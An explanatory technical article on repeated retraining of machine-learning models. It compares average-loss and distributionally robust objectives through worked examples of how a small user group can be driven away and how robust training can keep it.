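# Repeated retraining with robust and average-loss objectives, and which ends up fairer

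## What repeated retraining is, and what makes one end state fairer than another

Repeated retraining means deploying a machine-learning model, collecting data from the people who use it, training a new model on that data, and repeating the process. Developers retrain because the world changes and old data becomes outdated. But the new data comes only from people who still use the product, and whether people keep using it may depend on how well the last model worked for them.

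Speech recognition is a convenient example of repeated retraining. In *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*, Amazon tells Alexa customers that it trains its models on their interactions, and that it needs speech from a diverse range of customers to cope with different accents and dialects. Suppose a recogniser makes more mistakes with some accents, and some speakers with those accents stop using it. The next batch of recordings then contains less of their speech, so training the next model puts less weight on getting their speech right, and more of them may leave. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) start from this case in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, and a review of the field, *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), describes the same cycle.

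The unequal error rates are well documented. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) reports average word error rates for four commercial recognisers on speech from the Pacific Northwest: 15% for Caucasian American speakers, 20% for African American, 21% for Yakama and 23% for ChicanX speakers. Newer systems do not reliably close such gaps. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets, and found a statistically significant narrowing between standard and minority accents on only two. Those recognisers came from different developers, though, so the result does not show that departing users caused the gaps to last. Evidence on users leaving is more limited. In the survey reported in *This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026), 49.8% of 215 speakers of underrepresented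 American dialects listed "stop using technology" among their ways of coping with failures, but this does not show how long they stopped.

In each round of training, the developer can minimize the average error or the error on the worst-served part of the data. The question is which objective leads to a fairer end state when it is applied repeatedly to the people who remain.

### Average-loss training

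A loss is a number that measures how badly a model does on one example, such as 1 for a wrong word and 0 for a right one. The group loss R is a model's average loss on members of one group. The group share α is the fraction of current users, and so of the training data, that comes from that group.

Average-loss training, which the literature calls empirical risk minimisation (ERM), picks the model with the lowest average loss over the training data. Since the data is a mixture of groups, that average is a sum of group losses weighted by group shares. For a group A with 90% of the users and a group B with 10%, it is

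average loss = 0.9 × R(A) + 0.1 × R(B).

Cutting A's loss by 0.01 therefore counts as much as cutting B's by 0.09. A change that lowers A's loss by 0.02 and raises B's by 0.17 still counts as a slight improvement.

Suppose a toy model is a single number θ that has to match every user's value, with the squared distance as the loss. Everyone in group A has the value 0 and everyone in group B has the value 1. The average loss is 0.9θ² + 0.1(1 − θ)², which is lowest at θ = 0.1. Group A then has a loss of 0.01 and group B a loss of 0.81, while the average is only 0.09. Hashimoto and colleagues call a low average loss with a high loss for a small group representation disparity, and they call its growth over rounds of retraining disparity amplification. Both depend on the groups needing different values of θ, because if one value suited everybody, the groups' weights in the average would not matter.

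### Robust training

Robust training, or distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), replaces the average over the observed data with the worst average over a whole set of reweighted versions of it. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, write the objective as a minimum over models of a maximum over distributions:

minimise over θ: the maximum, over all Q in the set, of the average loss of θ under Q.

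For any candidate model, the inner step finds the reweighting Q on which that model does worst. The outer step picks the model with the lowest worst-case loss. The model it picks therefore depends on which reweightings the set contains.

When the developer knows which group each example comes from, the set can consist of all mixtures of the groups. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it is highest when all the weight is on the group with the highest loss. The objective therefore reduces to minimising the highest group loss, which is called group DRO. *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces* (2026) sets out the version for a finite dataset, in which the developer averages each group's losses over that group's own examples, so group size does not affect the objective. In the toy model, group DRO gives θ = 0.5 and a loss of 0.25 for both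 groups. This greatly reduces B's loss but raises the average loss from 0.09 to 0.25.

Often the developer does not know the groups. A speech company may have no record of its users' accents, and it may be unclear beforehand which accents matter. The alternative is an uncertainty ball: the set of all reweightings that lie within a chosen distance r, the radius, of the observed data. Hashimoto and colleagues measure the distance with the chi-square divergence. For N data points with new weights q₁ to q_N that sum to 1, this is

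distance = (1/N) × the sum over all points of (N × qᵢ − 1)².

It is zero when every point keeps its original weight of 1/N and grows as the weights become uneven. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Levy, Carmon and colleagues, 2020) uses the same formula with an extra factor of ½, so its radii are half as large for the same ball.

For example, a model might have losses of 0, 2, 2 and 4 on four data points. The worst weights within each radius are as follows.

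| Radius r | Weight on the loss of 0 | Weight on each loss of 2 | Weight on the loss of 4 | Worst-case average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| 1/8 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 2.5 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4.0 |

At radius zero the objective is just the average loss. As the radius grows, weight moves from the point with the lowest loss to the point with the highest. In the two middle rows, each point's weight is proportional to how far its loss is above a cut-off, and points below the cut-off get no weight. At r = 1/2 the cut-off is 0, so the weights are proportional to the losses. These weights apply to only one model. If the developer changes the model to reduce the loss of 4, other losses may rise, and the worst-case weights move towards them.

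An uncertainty ball can protect a group that nobody has labelled, but it can also put weight on the wrong examples. Suppose the points with losses of 0 and 4 come from group A and the two points with losses of 2 come from group B. Both groups have an average loss of 2, so the group DRO objective does not favour either one. But the ball with r = 1/2 puts half the total weight on a single hard example from group A. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that if a group that does well on average has a tail of high losses, their method may improve that tail instead of helping the group that needs it.

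The radius also matters. A group that makes up a share α of the data, and has no points in common with the rest, lies at a distance of 1/α − 1 from the whole. This distance is 3 for a quarter of the data, as in the last row of the table, and 9 for a tenth. Hashimoto and colleagues use a radius of (1/α − 1)², which is 81 for a tenth of the data. A ball that wide contains the small group, but it also contains every slice of the data down to about 1.2% of the total, whether or not the slice corresponds to a real group. Sagawa and colleagues warn that such general balls can produce overly pessimistic models, which guard against implausible distributions.

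### Fixed points, and whether retraining reaches them

So far the data has been fixed. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives a general framework for data that changes in response to the deployed model. In its notation, D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from deploying model θ. Repeated retraining on average loss replaces the current model θ with the model that has the lowest average loss on D(θ). Robust retraining does the same with the robust objective. The theory is called performative prediction because predictions help produce the data they are later tested on. For example, a model can change the data by causing users to leave. A retention function maps a group's loss to the fraction of its members who stay.

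A fixed point is a model and a population that retraining leaves unchanged. One line of arithmetic is enough to show how fixed points behave:

next x = 1 + b × current x.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, derives a map of this form for a predictor whose target is partly a fixed signal and partly an echo of the last prediction, with b as the strength of the echo. The fixed point is x = 1/(1 − b), whenever b is not 1. What happens on the way there depends on b:

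- With b = 0.5 the fixed point is 2. Starting from 0, the sequence runs 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875, and closes in on 2.
- With b = −1 the fixed point is 0.5. Starting from 0, the sequence runs 1, 0, 1, 0, and never gets any closer.
- With b = 2 the fixed point is −1. Starting close by, at −0.9, the sequence runs −0.8, −0.6, −0.2, 0.6, 2.2, and moves away for good.

So retraining can fail to reach a fixed point even when one exists, unless it starts there. A fixed point is stable if the process returns to it after a small disturbance. In this map, that happens when b is strictly between −1 and 1.

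Below, a fixed point is "stable" only if retraining returns to it after being moved away. Perdomo and colleagues use the word more broadly and call a model "performatively stable" if it is a fixed point, whether or not retraining leads to it. One of their examples has a single performatively stable model, at 0, but retraining from elsewhere produces 1, −1, 1, −1 without end. Another has no fixed point because the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below ½ and 0 otherwise, so each new model is wrong as soon as the developer deploys it.

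A model at a fixed point is also not necessarily a good one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in their survey *Performative Prediction*, compare fixed points to echo chambers, because the data collected at one gives no reason to change the model, even if a better model exists. In the toy model, suppose all of group B has left and nobody from it comes back. Average-loss training on the remaining users gives θ = 0, with a loss of zero, and retraining gives θ = 0 again, so this is a fixed point. But any member of group B who tried the model would have a loss of 1.

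### Four measures of "fairer"

One end state can be fairer than another in several senses, and researchers in this debate do not all measure the same one.

The *loss gap* is the difference between the group losses, |R(A) − R(B)|, and the *share gap* is the difference between the group shares, |α(A) − α(B)|. *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses both. Hashimoto and colleagues use the *worst-group loss*, which is the highest of the group losses. They take its highest value over all rounds, so the measure still makes sense if retraining never settles. They connect it to the political philosopher John Rawls, who held that a fair arrangement makes the worst-off group as well off as possible. The *total loss* is the sum of everyone's losses and corresponds to the utilitarian view, which Rawls opposed. Hashimoto and colleagues note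 the standard objections to Rawls, including that his view is extremely averse to risk, but do not try to settle the dispute.

Total loss here covers everyone in the original population, and people who have left are counted at the loss the current model would give them. If it covered only current users, it could fall because the worst-served users had left, as in the toy model, where their total loss falls to zero. This convention is imperfect, because someone who has gone back to typing no longer suffers from the recogniser's mistakes, though they have lost the use of it.

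The measures can disagree. Consider an original population of 900 people in group A and 100 in group B, and two invented end states.

| | End state X | End state Y |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of group A | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Loss of group B | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Shares of current users | 95% and 5% | 90% and 10% |
| Loss gap | 0.20 | 0 |
| Worst-group loss | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Share gap | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Total loss | 120 | 320 |

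Y is fairer by the loss gap and the share gap, while X is fairer by the worst-group loss and the total loss. Y achieves equality by making the model worse for everyone than it is in X, so it would be strange to prefer Y for its loss gap alone. But Y keeps more of group B among its users, which may matter for what later models learn.

The share gap is zero only when the groups are equally large, so a 90/10 split counts against a system even if the population itself splits that way. The measure can also miss unfairness. In one example from Jin and colleagues, the shares stay at 70% and 30%, so the share gap never changes, but members of the larger group can change their features more easily to get a favourable decision. Retraining raises the threshold in response and ends with 100% accuracy for the larger group and 88% for the smaller.

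On fixed data, if each method finds the best available model for its own objective, group DRO's worst-group loss will be no higher than that of average-loss training, and its total loss will be no lower. Repeated retraining removes both guarantees, because after a few rounds the two methods are training on different populations. Robust retraining can then have a lower total loss, by keeping people whom average-loss retraining would have lost, or a higher worst-group loss, by never converging.

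One view is that robust retraining ends up fairer, for two reasons. It keeps the small group that average-loss retraining drives away, as Hashimoto and colleagues argue, and it converges to a fixed point under standard regularity conditions, as Wang, Wang and Johansson (2026) prove in *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation*. Jin and colleagues hold instead that applying standard robust training at every round can disrupt convergence, so there may be no fair end state to reach. A third view is that average-loss retraining can serve every group well without a robust objective, provided users can choose between several providers.

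## How retraining on average loss can drive a small group away

The case for robust retraining starts from the claim that retraining on average loss can turn a system that serves two groups equally well into one that serves only the larger group. Hashimoto and colleagues support this claim with a small model of who stays and who leaves. Working through the model by hand shows how the damage happens and which changes to its assumptions would prevent it.

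### Who stays, who leaves and who arrives

In this model, a group's users in the next round are the current users who stay plus the people who have just arrived:

λₖ(t+1) = λₖ(t) × ν(Rₖ(θ(t))) + bₖ.

- λₖ(t) is the expected number of users from group k in round t.
- θ(t) is the model in use in that round, and Rₖ(θ(t)) is the group's loss under it.
- ν is the retention function. It is smooth and strictly decreasing, so a higher loss always means that fewer people stay.
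- bₖ is the number of newcomers from group k in each round. It does not depend on the model.

Group k's share of users, αₖ, is λₖ divided by the total number of users. The developer trains the next model on data drawn from the groups in these proportions, and the cycle repeats. The simplest retention function is ν(R) = 1 − R, where the loss R is the error rate. With this function, a recogniser that gets 20% of a group's requests wrong loses 20% of that group's users each round.

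The model greatly simplifies user behavior by assuming that all groups share one retention function, that nobody hears about the product from a friend, and that people's decisions depend only on the current trained model, not on earlier ones.

If a group's loss stayed constant, its size would settle at b/(1 − ν), where departures match arrivals. With 1,000 newcomers a round, a group with 80% retention would settle at 5,000 users and a group with 60% retention at 2,500. A modest difference in retention therefore produces a twofold difference in training data. Without retraining, this difference would have no further effect, but when the developer retrains, it influences the next model.

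### When a fair fixed point is unstable

Suppose the system is at a fair fixed point, where two groups have equal sizes and equal losses, and one group becomes slightly larger by chance. The next average-loss model shifts slightly towards the larger group. That group's loss falls and its retention rises, while the opposite happens to the other group, which creates new imbalance. Some of the old imbalance also disappears, because some of the extra users leave and new users join both groups in equal numbers. The fair point is unstable if the new imbalance is larger than the amount that disappears.

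Proposition 1 of Hashimoto and colleagues makes this exact for any fixed point. It uses the Jacobian J, a table of how much each group's next count changes when a current count changes slightly:

J = diag(ν) + diag(λν′) × (∂R/∂θ) × (∂θ/∂α) × (∂α/∂λ).

diag(…) is a diagonal matrix with one entry per group, and ν′ is the slope of the retention function, which is negative. The term diag(ν) accounts for current users who stay. The long product represents the feedback, read from right to left: a change in the counts changes the shares, the shares change the model, the model changes the losses, and the losses change how many people stay. An eigenvalue of J is the factor by which one round multiplies a disturbance of a particular shape. The fixed point is unstable if any eigenvalue exceeds 1 in absolute value.

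At a fair fixed point with k equally large groups, Corollary 1 reduces this to a single inequality. The point is unstable if

ρ > k × (1 − ν) / |ν′|.

The number ρ measures how strongly a change in the shares moves the group losses. It is the largest eigenvalue of ∇L H⁻¹ ∇Lᵀ, where ∇L contains the gradient of each group's loss with respect to the model's parameters and H is the curvature of the average loss. The gradients are large when the groups need very different models, which makes ρ larger. When the average loss is sharply curved, the model moves little as the shares change, so ρ is smaller. If one model is best for every group, all the gradients are zero, so ρ is zero and the fair point is stable.

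Rearranging the inequality gives the factor by which a small gap grows each round:

multiplier = ν + |ν′| × ρ / k.

The ν term is the old imbalance that remains because people stay, and the rest is new imbalance from the shift in the model. Newcomers add nothing to the gap, since equal numbers join each group.

### Two groups at +1 and −1

Hashimoto and colleagues illustrate the condition with mean estimation. As in the earlier toy model, they fit a single number θ with squared loss, but here everyone in one group has the value +1 and everyone in the other has −1. The retention function is e^(−loss), and b newcomers join each group every round.

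The average-loss model is the mean of the users' values. With equal groups, the mean is 0 and both groups have a loss of 1. About 37% of users (1/e) stay, and each group has about 1.58b members. This fixed point is fair but unstable. At θ = 0, the two losses have slopes of −2 and 2, and the average loss has a curvature of 2. (The paper prints the inverse, ½, for the curvature, but its result is right.) With one parameter, ρ is the sum of the squared slopes divided by the curvature, or 8/2 = 4. This is slightly above the stability threshold of 2 × (1 − 1/e)/(1/e) ≈ 3.44.

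The multiplier is 1/e + (1/e) × 4/2 = 3/e, or about 1.10. It also follows from the example. If the share gap is g, the shares are (1 + g)/2 and (1 − g)/2, so the mean of the users' values is g. The larger group then has a loss of (1 − g)², which is about 1 − 2g for small g, and its retention is about (1/e)(1 + 2g). The group also started at 1 + g times its fixed-point size, so the number who stay is about 1 + 3g times the number at the fixed point. After equal numbers of new users join each group, the gap is 3g/e.

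The table shows a population that starts with a gap of 10 percentage points. The last column gives the average loss over current users, which in this example equals 1 − g².

| Round | Users, larger group | Users, smaller group | Share gap (points) | Loss, larger group | Loss, smaller group | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.74b | 1.42b | 10.0 | 0.81 | 1.21 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 1.77b | 1.42b | 10.9 | 0.79 | 1.23 | 0.99 |
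| 2 | 1.80b | 1.42b | 12.0 | 0.77 | 1.25 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 2.16b | 1.29b | 25.3 | 0.56 | 1.57 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 3.68b | 1.12b | 53.4 | 0.22 | 2.35 | 0.72 |
| Limit | no limit | 1.02b | 100 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

The model ends up almost exactly at the larger group's value. Almost nobody in that group leaves, so it gains about b users a round and grows without limit. The smaller group never vanishes, because b new people keep trying the product each round. But their loss is close to 4, so only about 2% of them stay for a second round. Hashimoto and colleagues describe the two unfair outcomes, one at each group's mean, as the only other fixed points. The model and the groups' shares of users do settle there, but the larger group's headcount keeps growing.

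The developer might not notice anything wrong, because the average loss over current users, which the training minimises, falls towards zero. But the product gets worse by all four measures of fairness set out earlier. The loss gap, the share gap and the worst-group loss all rise, and the total loss over an original population with equal groups rises from an average of 1 per person to an average of 2.

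Chance alone can start this drift, because the developer trains on a finite sample. With 1,000 newcomers per group each round, random variation typically produces a gap of nearly two points, and a small gap then doubles about every seven rounds. Hashimoto and colleagues see the same drift in a simulated classification task where the groups start out equal.

### When the gap closes instead

The outcome depends on the retention function. Suppose users are less forgiving, so the fraction who stay is e^(−2·loss). The fair model is still 0 and both groups still have a loss of 1, but now ν is e⁻² and |ν′| is 2e⁻². The multiplier becomes e⁻² + 2e⁻² × 4/2 = 5/e², or about 0.68. A gap of 10.0 points shrinks to 6.8, then 4.7, then 3.2, and average-loss retraining returns to the fair point on its own.

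Less forgiving users make the system more stable because so few of them stay, and an imbalance can only build up among users who stay. At the fair point only 14% of users remain from one round to the next, so about 86% of the training data comes from newcomers, who arrive in equal numbers from each group. With the original retention function, newcomers make up 63%.

The same calculation works for any retention function of the form e^(−c·loss), where a larger c means less patient users. The multiplier is (1 + 2c)/e^c, which is above 1 when c is between 0 and about 1.26. For these functions, the fair point is therefore unstable if more than about 28% of users stay each round. Many real products keep far more of their users than that between rounds of retraining, which supports the worry. But high retention can also make departures from the fair point grow slowly. At c = 0.1, where about 90%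 of users stay, the multiplier is 1.09.

People also leave for reasons unrelated to the model, such as changing phones. If each round also lost one in ten of the remaining users this way, the multiplier in the original example would fall from 1.10 to 0.99, and a small gap would slowly close. So the example is close to the boundary between a growing gap and a closing one. It proves that a gap can grow, but how often this happens depends on retention rates that someone would have to measure.

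Stability in this sense also covers only small disturbances. With retention e^(−2·loss), a gap of 10 points closes, but a large enough gap does not. If the larger group already has more than about 5b users and the smaller has about b, the model is so close to the larger group's value that the larger group's members stay and accumulate, and the gap keeps growing. A product dominated by one group of users in its early years could therefore end up unfair, even though the same rule would have kept it fair if the groups had started out balanced.

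### Absolute loss makes the model jump

With squared loss, the model moves gradually as the shares change. Hashimoto and colleagues show that the situation is worse with absolute loss, |θ − value|, for which the best model is the median of the users' values.

Take the same two groups. For a model θ between −1 and 1 and a share gap g in favour of the group at +1, the average loss is

1 − g × θ.

When g is zero, every θ from −1 to 1 gives the same average loss. For any positive g, the average loss falls steadily as θ rises to 1, so the best model is exactly the larger group's value. A sample with 501 users from the larger group and 499 from the smaller is enough to drop the larger group's loss to 0 and raise the smaller group's to 2 in a single round.

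No retention function can fix this. Because ν is decreasing, the group with zero loss keeps a larger fraction of its members than the group with a loss of 2. It also starts out larger, and both groups receive the same number of newcomers, so it remains the larger group in the next round and the model does not move. The steeper rule e^(−2·loss), which rescued the fair point under squared loss, does not help here.

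Squared loss and absolute loss behave differently because their curvature H differs. Squared loss is strongly convex, meaning its curve bends upwards by at least a fixed amount everywhere, which limits how far the minimum can move when the weights change a little. Absolute loss has no curvature between the two groups, so its minimum can jump from one group to the other. The jump is abrupt partly because everyone in a group has the same value. If the values within each group were spread out and overlapped, the median would move continuously, though it could still move fast.

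### Where the newcomers come from

So far, equal numbers of newcomers have joined both groups. The stable case depends largely on this assumption, which poorly describes a group that is small in the population to begin with.

If one group has more newcomers than the other, the ±1 example has no fair fixed point. Equal losses require θ = 0, which requires equally large groups. But groups with equal losses have equal retention, so the one with more newcomers ends up larger. The gap between the groups' shares of the population can then grow even in the case with less forgiving users, where retention is e^(−2·loss). With 60 newcomers in one group for every 40 in the other, a population that starts with the same 60/40 split goes from a gap of 20 points to one of 66 in ten rounds, and the gap continues to widen. Hashimoto and colleagues make the general point that the long-run outcome depends on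 whether a fair fixed point exists and whether it is stable.

Arrivals may also follow the current shares. In the model in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026), a newcomer is more likely to belong to whichever group is already more common on the platform, as one would expect if people join on the recommendation of friends. Suppose the total number of newcomers is fixed and they split exactly as the current users do. Then arrivals no longer pull the shares back towards equality, and the multiplier at the fair point becomes

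1 + |ν′| × ρ / k.

This value is above 1 whenever the groups need different models and the retention function slopes downward at that point, so average-loss retraining no longer has a stable case. In the ±1 example, the value is 1.74 with retention e^(−loss) and 1.54 with e^(−2·loss).

Saig and Rosenfeld (2025), in *Evolutionary Prediction Games*, reach a similar conclusion in a more general setting. They use evolutionary game theory, which studies how the shares of competing types change when the more successful ones grow faster. Here the types are groups of users, success is the accuracy the model gives them, and no newcomers arrive from outside. They prove that if the developer deploys the most accurate available classifier in every round, every stable end state contains just one group. Mixed states can be fixed points, but they are unstable.

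The proof rests on the shape of the curve that shows the lowest possible average loss at each mixture of the groups. For any fixed model, the average loss is a straight line in the group shares. The curve follows the lowest of these lines at each mixture, so it bulges upwards. In the ±1 example it is 1 − g², which is highest at the fair point and lowest where one group has everything. The slope of the curve equals the difference between the two groups' losses. Since the group with the lower loss grows, the shares always move down the curve towards one of its ends, where only one group remains. The system therefore drifts towards the population that is easiest to predict. In the same setting, a classifier that the developer never updates also ends up with a single group, the one it served best at the outset. With retraining, the group that survives can depend on the initial shares.

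Saig and Rosenfeld also show that the result can fail when training doesn't minimise exactly the quantity that users care about, and in practice developers train on a substitute. Their example is a support vector machine, a classifier that penalises points by how far they fall on the wrong side of a margin. Each group contains a common class and a rare class, and training on one group alone biases the classifier against that group's rare class. The two groups have opposite imbalances, so the biases cancel when both are present. A group that grows at the other's expense then loses accuracy, so the mixed state is stable.

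Memorising noisy labels can have the same effect. In a simulation with handwritten digits, one group had mostly even digits and the other mostly odd, and a fifth of the labels for each group's common digits were wrong. The neural network fitted nearly all of its training data, including the errors, and the process had only one end state, in which both groups remained. But in a simulation with ordinary photographs as one group and their mirror images as the other, the state with both groups was unstable, even though it was more accurate (93.5%, against 92.6% for a single group). The users in both cases were simulated, and the theorem describes only the limit, not how long a group takes to disappear. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) examines growing disparity with classifiers trained under fairness constraints.

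A lopsided user base alone is not evidence of this feedback. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates a platform that starts with 496 users in one group and 504 in the other. Users leave when they receive no recommendation, and a newcomer replaces each one. The second group ends at 8.9% of users. The shares change because of who receives recommendations, and this can happen without a training objective that neglects small groups.

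### Groups that one model can serve

ρ is zero when the same model suits everyone. *Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a recent study of recommender systems, gives a fuller account of how much the groups must conflict before one of them leaves. In its model, a fraction p of people like popular items and the rest like niche ones. The recommender predicts each visitor's taste from their features and trains on average squared error. A group visits more often if the recommender is right about more than half of its members, and less often if it is right about fewer than half. People who stop visiting remain part of the population, and nobody new joins it.

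When the two classes have features that point in broadly similar directions, the niche class starts to disengage once p exceeds a threshold. It disengages completely if a further condition keeps the threshold from rising as the class withdraws. In one simulated set-up the threshold is 0.35, so the niche class leaves at p = 0.5 and both classes stay at p = 0.25. The class that survives need not be a majority of the population, because the threshold also depends on how the features of each class are distributed. If the average features of the two classes point in sufficiently opposite directions, both classes stay whatever the value of p. This condition arises partly because the classifier's dividing line has to pass through the origin, but the idea is the same as with ρ, that the small group is safe if serving it barely worsens the recommendations for the large group. The recommender also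 never drives both classes away at once, since it would have to do worse than guessing on each.

The threshold moves as people come and go, so retention in the first rounds can mislead a developer. In one simulation, p is 0.5 and both classes start with a visit rate of 0.5. The threshold is initially 0.532, so both classes begin to visit more often. By the time their rates reach about 0.60 and 0.51, the threshold has fallen to 0.49, which is below p. The niche class then starts to visit less often and eventually leaves.

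Shashidhar and colleagues also fitted their model to about 410 million interactions from a commercial music platform. Close to half of the listeners who mostly played niche items stopped using the service, against about a quarter of those who mostly played popular ones. The fitted features met the condition for the niche class to disengage, and that class disengaged when the researchers ran the model forward. Average-loss retraining would produce this difference in departures, but so could other causes, such as a thin catalogue of niche music. The forward run can't settle the cause because it assumes, rather than tests, how listeners respond to errors.

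## The case that robust retraining keeps the small group

Average-loss retraining can drive a small group away because as the group shrinks, it counts for less in the next round of training and shrinks further. Hashimoto and colleagues argue that a robust objective breaks this loop even when the developer doesn't know who belongs to which group.

### Taking the shares out of the objective

Group DRO, which fairness researchers call minimax fairness, minimises the highest group loss. Each group loss is an average over that group's members, so a change in the group shares cannot change the objective or the model as long as the mix of people inside each group stays the same. The factor ∂θ/∂α in the Jacobian for the user counts is then zero, which leaves only diag(ν). Its eigenvalues are the groups' retention rates, which are below 1 if some members of every group leave each round. With unlimited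 data, the developer finds the final model in the first round, and each group's size then settles at b/(1 − ν).

*Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) gives an algorithm for finding such a model. It works like a game between a learner and a regulator. The learner trains the model with the lowest weighted sum of group losses. The regulator then multiplies each group's weight by an amount that grows exponentially with the group's loss, so groups with higher losses count for more in the next step. The final model picks at random among all the models the learner trained. The group shares only set the starting weights. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the highest group loss is within ε of the best possible after ln(K)/(2ε²) steps, or about 3,500 steps for two groups and an ε of 0.01. The proof assumes that the learner solves each weighted problem exactly, which is realistic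 for least-squares regression but not for most classifiers.

With finite data, the shares still matter in one way. A group's measured loss is an estimate, and the estimate gets worse as the group shrinks. Diana and colleagues bound the error for a group with n examples by a multiple of

√((log(1/δ) + d × log n) / n),

where δ is the allowed chance of failure and d measures how flexible the class of models is. The smallest group therefore dominates the error in the highest group loss. If a group falls from 10,000 examples to 100, the bound grows about sevenfold when d is large. A shrinking group could thus still get a worse model, because the developer has too little data to serve it well. But this effect is much weaker than the one under average loss, where the model would neglect a small group even if the developer had unlimited data about it.

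### Bounding every group's loss without labels

Without group labels, the developer cannot compute the highest group loss. Hashimoto and colleagues instead use the chi-square uncertainty ball and show in Proposition 2 how large it has to be.

Take a group with a share of 0.2. Since the group is one part of the overall data, its own distribution can put at most 1/0.2 = 5 times as much weight on any point as the overall data does. Relative to the original weights, the group's weights therefore lie between 0 and 5, so they differ from 1 by at most 4. The chi-square distance is the average of the squared differences, so it cannot exceed 16. The same steps work for any group with up to half of the data, and they put it within a radius of (1/α − 1)². The robust loss is the highest average loss over everything in the ball, so it is at least as high as the group's own loss:

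Rₖ(θ) ≤ robust loss of θ at radius (1/αₖ − 1)².

The developer needs only a lower limit on the smallest group's share, α_min, and sets the radius to (1/α_min − 1)². For every model θ, the robust loss is then an upper bound on the loss of each group above that size, so a model with a low robust loss has a low loss for all of them, including groups nobody has identified. This radius is larger than a group's actual distance from the overall distribution, which makes the bound looser but leaves room for a group to shrink below its assumed minimum.

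The worst case over a ball sounds hard to compute, but it has an equivalent form, the dual, that needs only an average over the observed data:

robust loss = minimum over η of: √(1 + r) × √(average of (loss − η)₊²) + η.

The subscript + means that negative values count as zero. (Hashimoto and colleagues print 2r instead of r, which matches a distance with an extra factor of ½, not the one they define.) η is the cut-off from the earlier worst-case weights, and the formula squares the amount by which each loss exceeds it. For the four points with losses of 0, 2, 2 and 4 and a radius of ½, the best η is 0. The average squared loss is 6, so the formula gives √1.5 × √6 = 3, the same worst-case average as before.

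To train a model, the developer fixes η and minimises the average of (loss − η)₊². Each example's gradient is then weighted by how far its loss exceeds η. If η is 1, an example with a loss of 3 gets twice the weight of one with a loss of 2, and an example with a loss of 0.9 gets none. This is a small change to ordinary gradient-based training, so it also works for neural networks. For convex losses, a simple search finds the best η. Otherwise, the developer can tune it as a hyperparameter.

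### A floor under every group's share

Proposition 2 covers only a single round, and if a group later shrinks below α_min, the ball may no longer contain it. Proposition 4 of Hashimoto and colleagues therefore gives a condition under which no group falls below α_min in the next round.

Let β be a group's share of the newcomers, and let ν_max be an upper limit on any group's retention. The proposition assumes that β and the group's current share are both above α_min, and that the total number of users is at most the number of newcomers per round divided by 1 − ν_max. The group's share then stays above α_min if

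1 − ν(R) ≤ (β / α_min) × (1 − ν_max).

The left side is the fraction of the group that leaves. On the right, 1 − ν_max is the smallest fraction that any group could lose. So the group loses members at most β/α_min times as fast as the most loyal group possible.

Suppose 1,000 people arrive each round, 300 of them from the small group. With α_min = 0.2 and ν_max = 0.9, there are at most 10,000 users, and the small group may lose up to 1.5 × 10% = 15% of its members a round. If it starts at the floor with 2,000 users, it keeps 1,700 and gains 300, so it stays at 2,000. There are at most 7,900 other users in the next round, so the small group's share is at least 20.2%. If it lost 20% of its members instead, its share could fall to 19.4%.

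The two propositions then apply in turn. While every group's share is above α_min, the robust loss bounds every group's loss. If that bound is low enough, every share stays above α_min in the next round, and the argument repeats without requiring any group to reach a fair fixed point.

The argument's weak step is its assumption that the robust loss will be low enough. Robust training finds the lowest robust loss available, but that may not meet the condition. With retention equal to 1 − R, the example requires a robust loss of at most 0.15, which may be impossible on a hard task. To check the condition, the developer would have to know how many people of each group arrive and how they respond to errors, but the method is meant for developers who cannot tell the groups apart. Hashimoto and colleagues call the condition "hard to verify in practice" and turn to experiments instead.

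Proposition 4 also does not prove that robust retraining converges. The shares could keep changing forever while staying above the floor, and the model would keep changing with them. The floor may still be enough for someone who cares about the highest loss over all rounds.

### The ±1 example with a robust objective

The effect of robust retraining can be calculated exactly in the ±1 example with squared loss and retention e^(−loss). A minimum share of 0.2 gives a radius of 16.

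Let p be the smaller group's share of the data. A reweighting that raises it to q lies at a distance of (q − p)²/(p(1 − p)). If the ball allows q to reach one half, the best robust model is exactly 0, because any move towards the larger group raises the loss of people to whom the worst case can give at least half the weight. With r = 16, this holds as long as

p + 4 × √(p(1 − p)) ≥ ½,

that is, while p is above about 1.5%. For any less extreme split, the robust model is 0 and both groups have a loss of 1. Both then keep 1/e of their members and gain b newcomers, so the difference between their head counts shrinks to 37% of its size each round. If the total number of users is already steady, as it is when the groups start with 1.74b and 1.42b users, the share gap shrinks at the same rate.

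| | Average-loss retraining | Robust retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Share gap in rounds 0, 1 and 2 (points) | 10.0, 10.9, 12.0 | 10.0, 3.7, 1.4 |
| Final model | The larger group's value | 0 |
| Final group losses | 0 and 4 | 1 and 1 |
| Final share of the smaller group | Approaches 0% | 50% |
| Average loss over an equal original population | 2 | 1 |
| Final number of users | Grows without limit | About 1.58b in each group |

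The robust end state is fairer by all four measures, including total loss. It compares less favorably on the number of users, which may be what a company cares about, because perfect service for one group keeps nearly all of its users, while mediocre service for both groups loses 63% of each every round.

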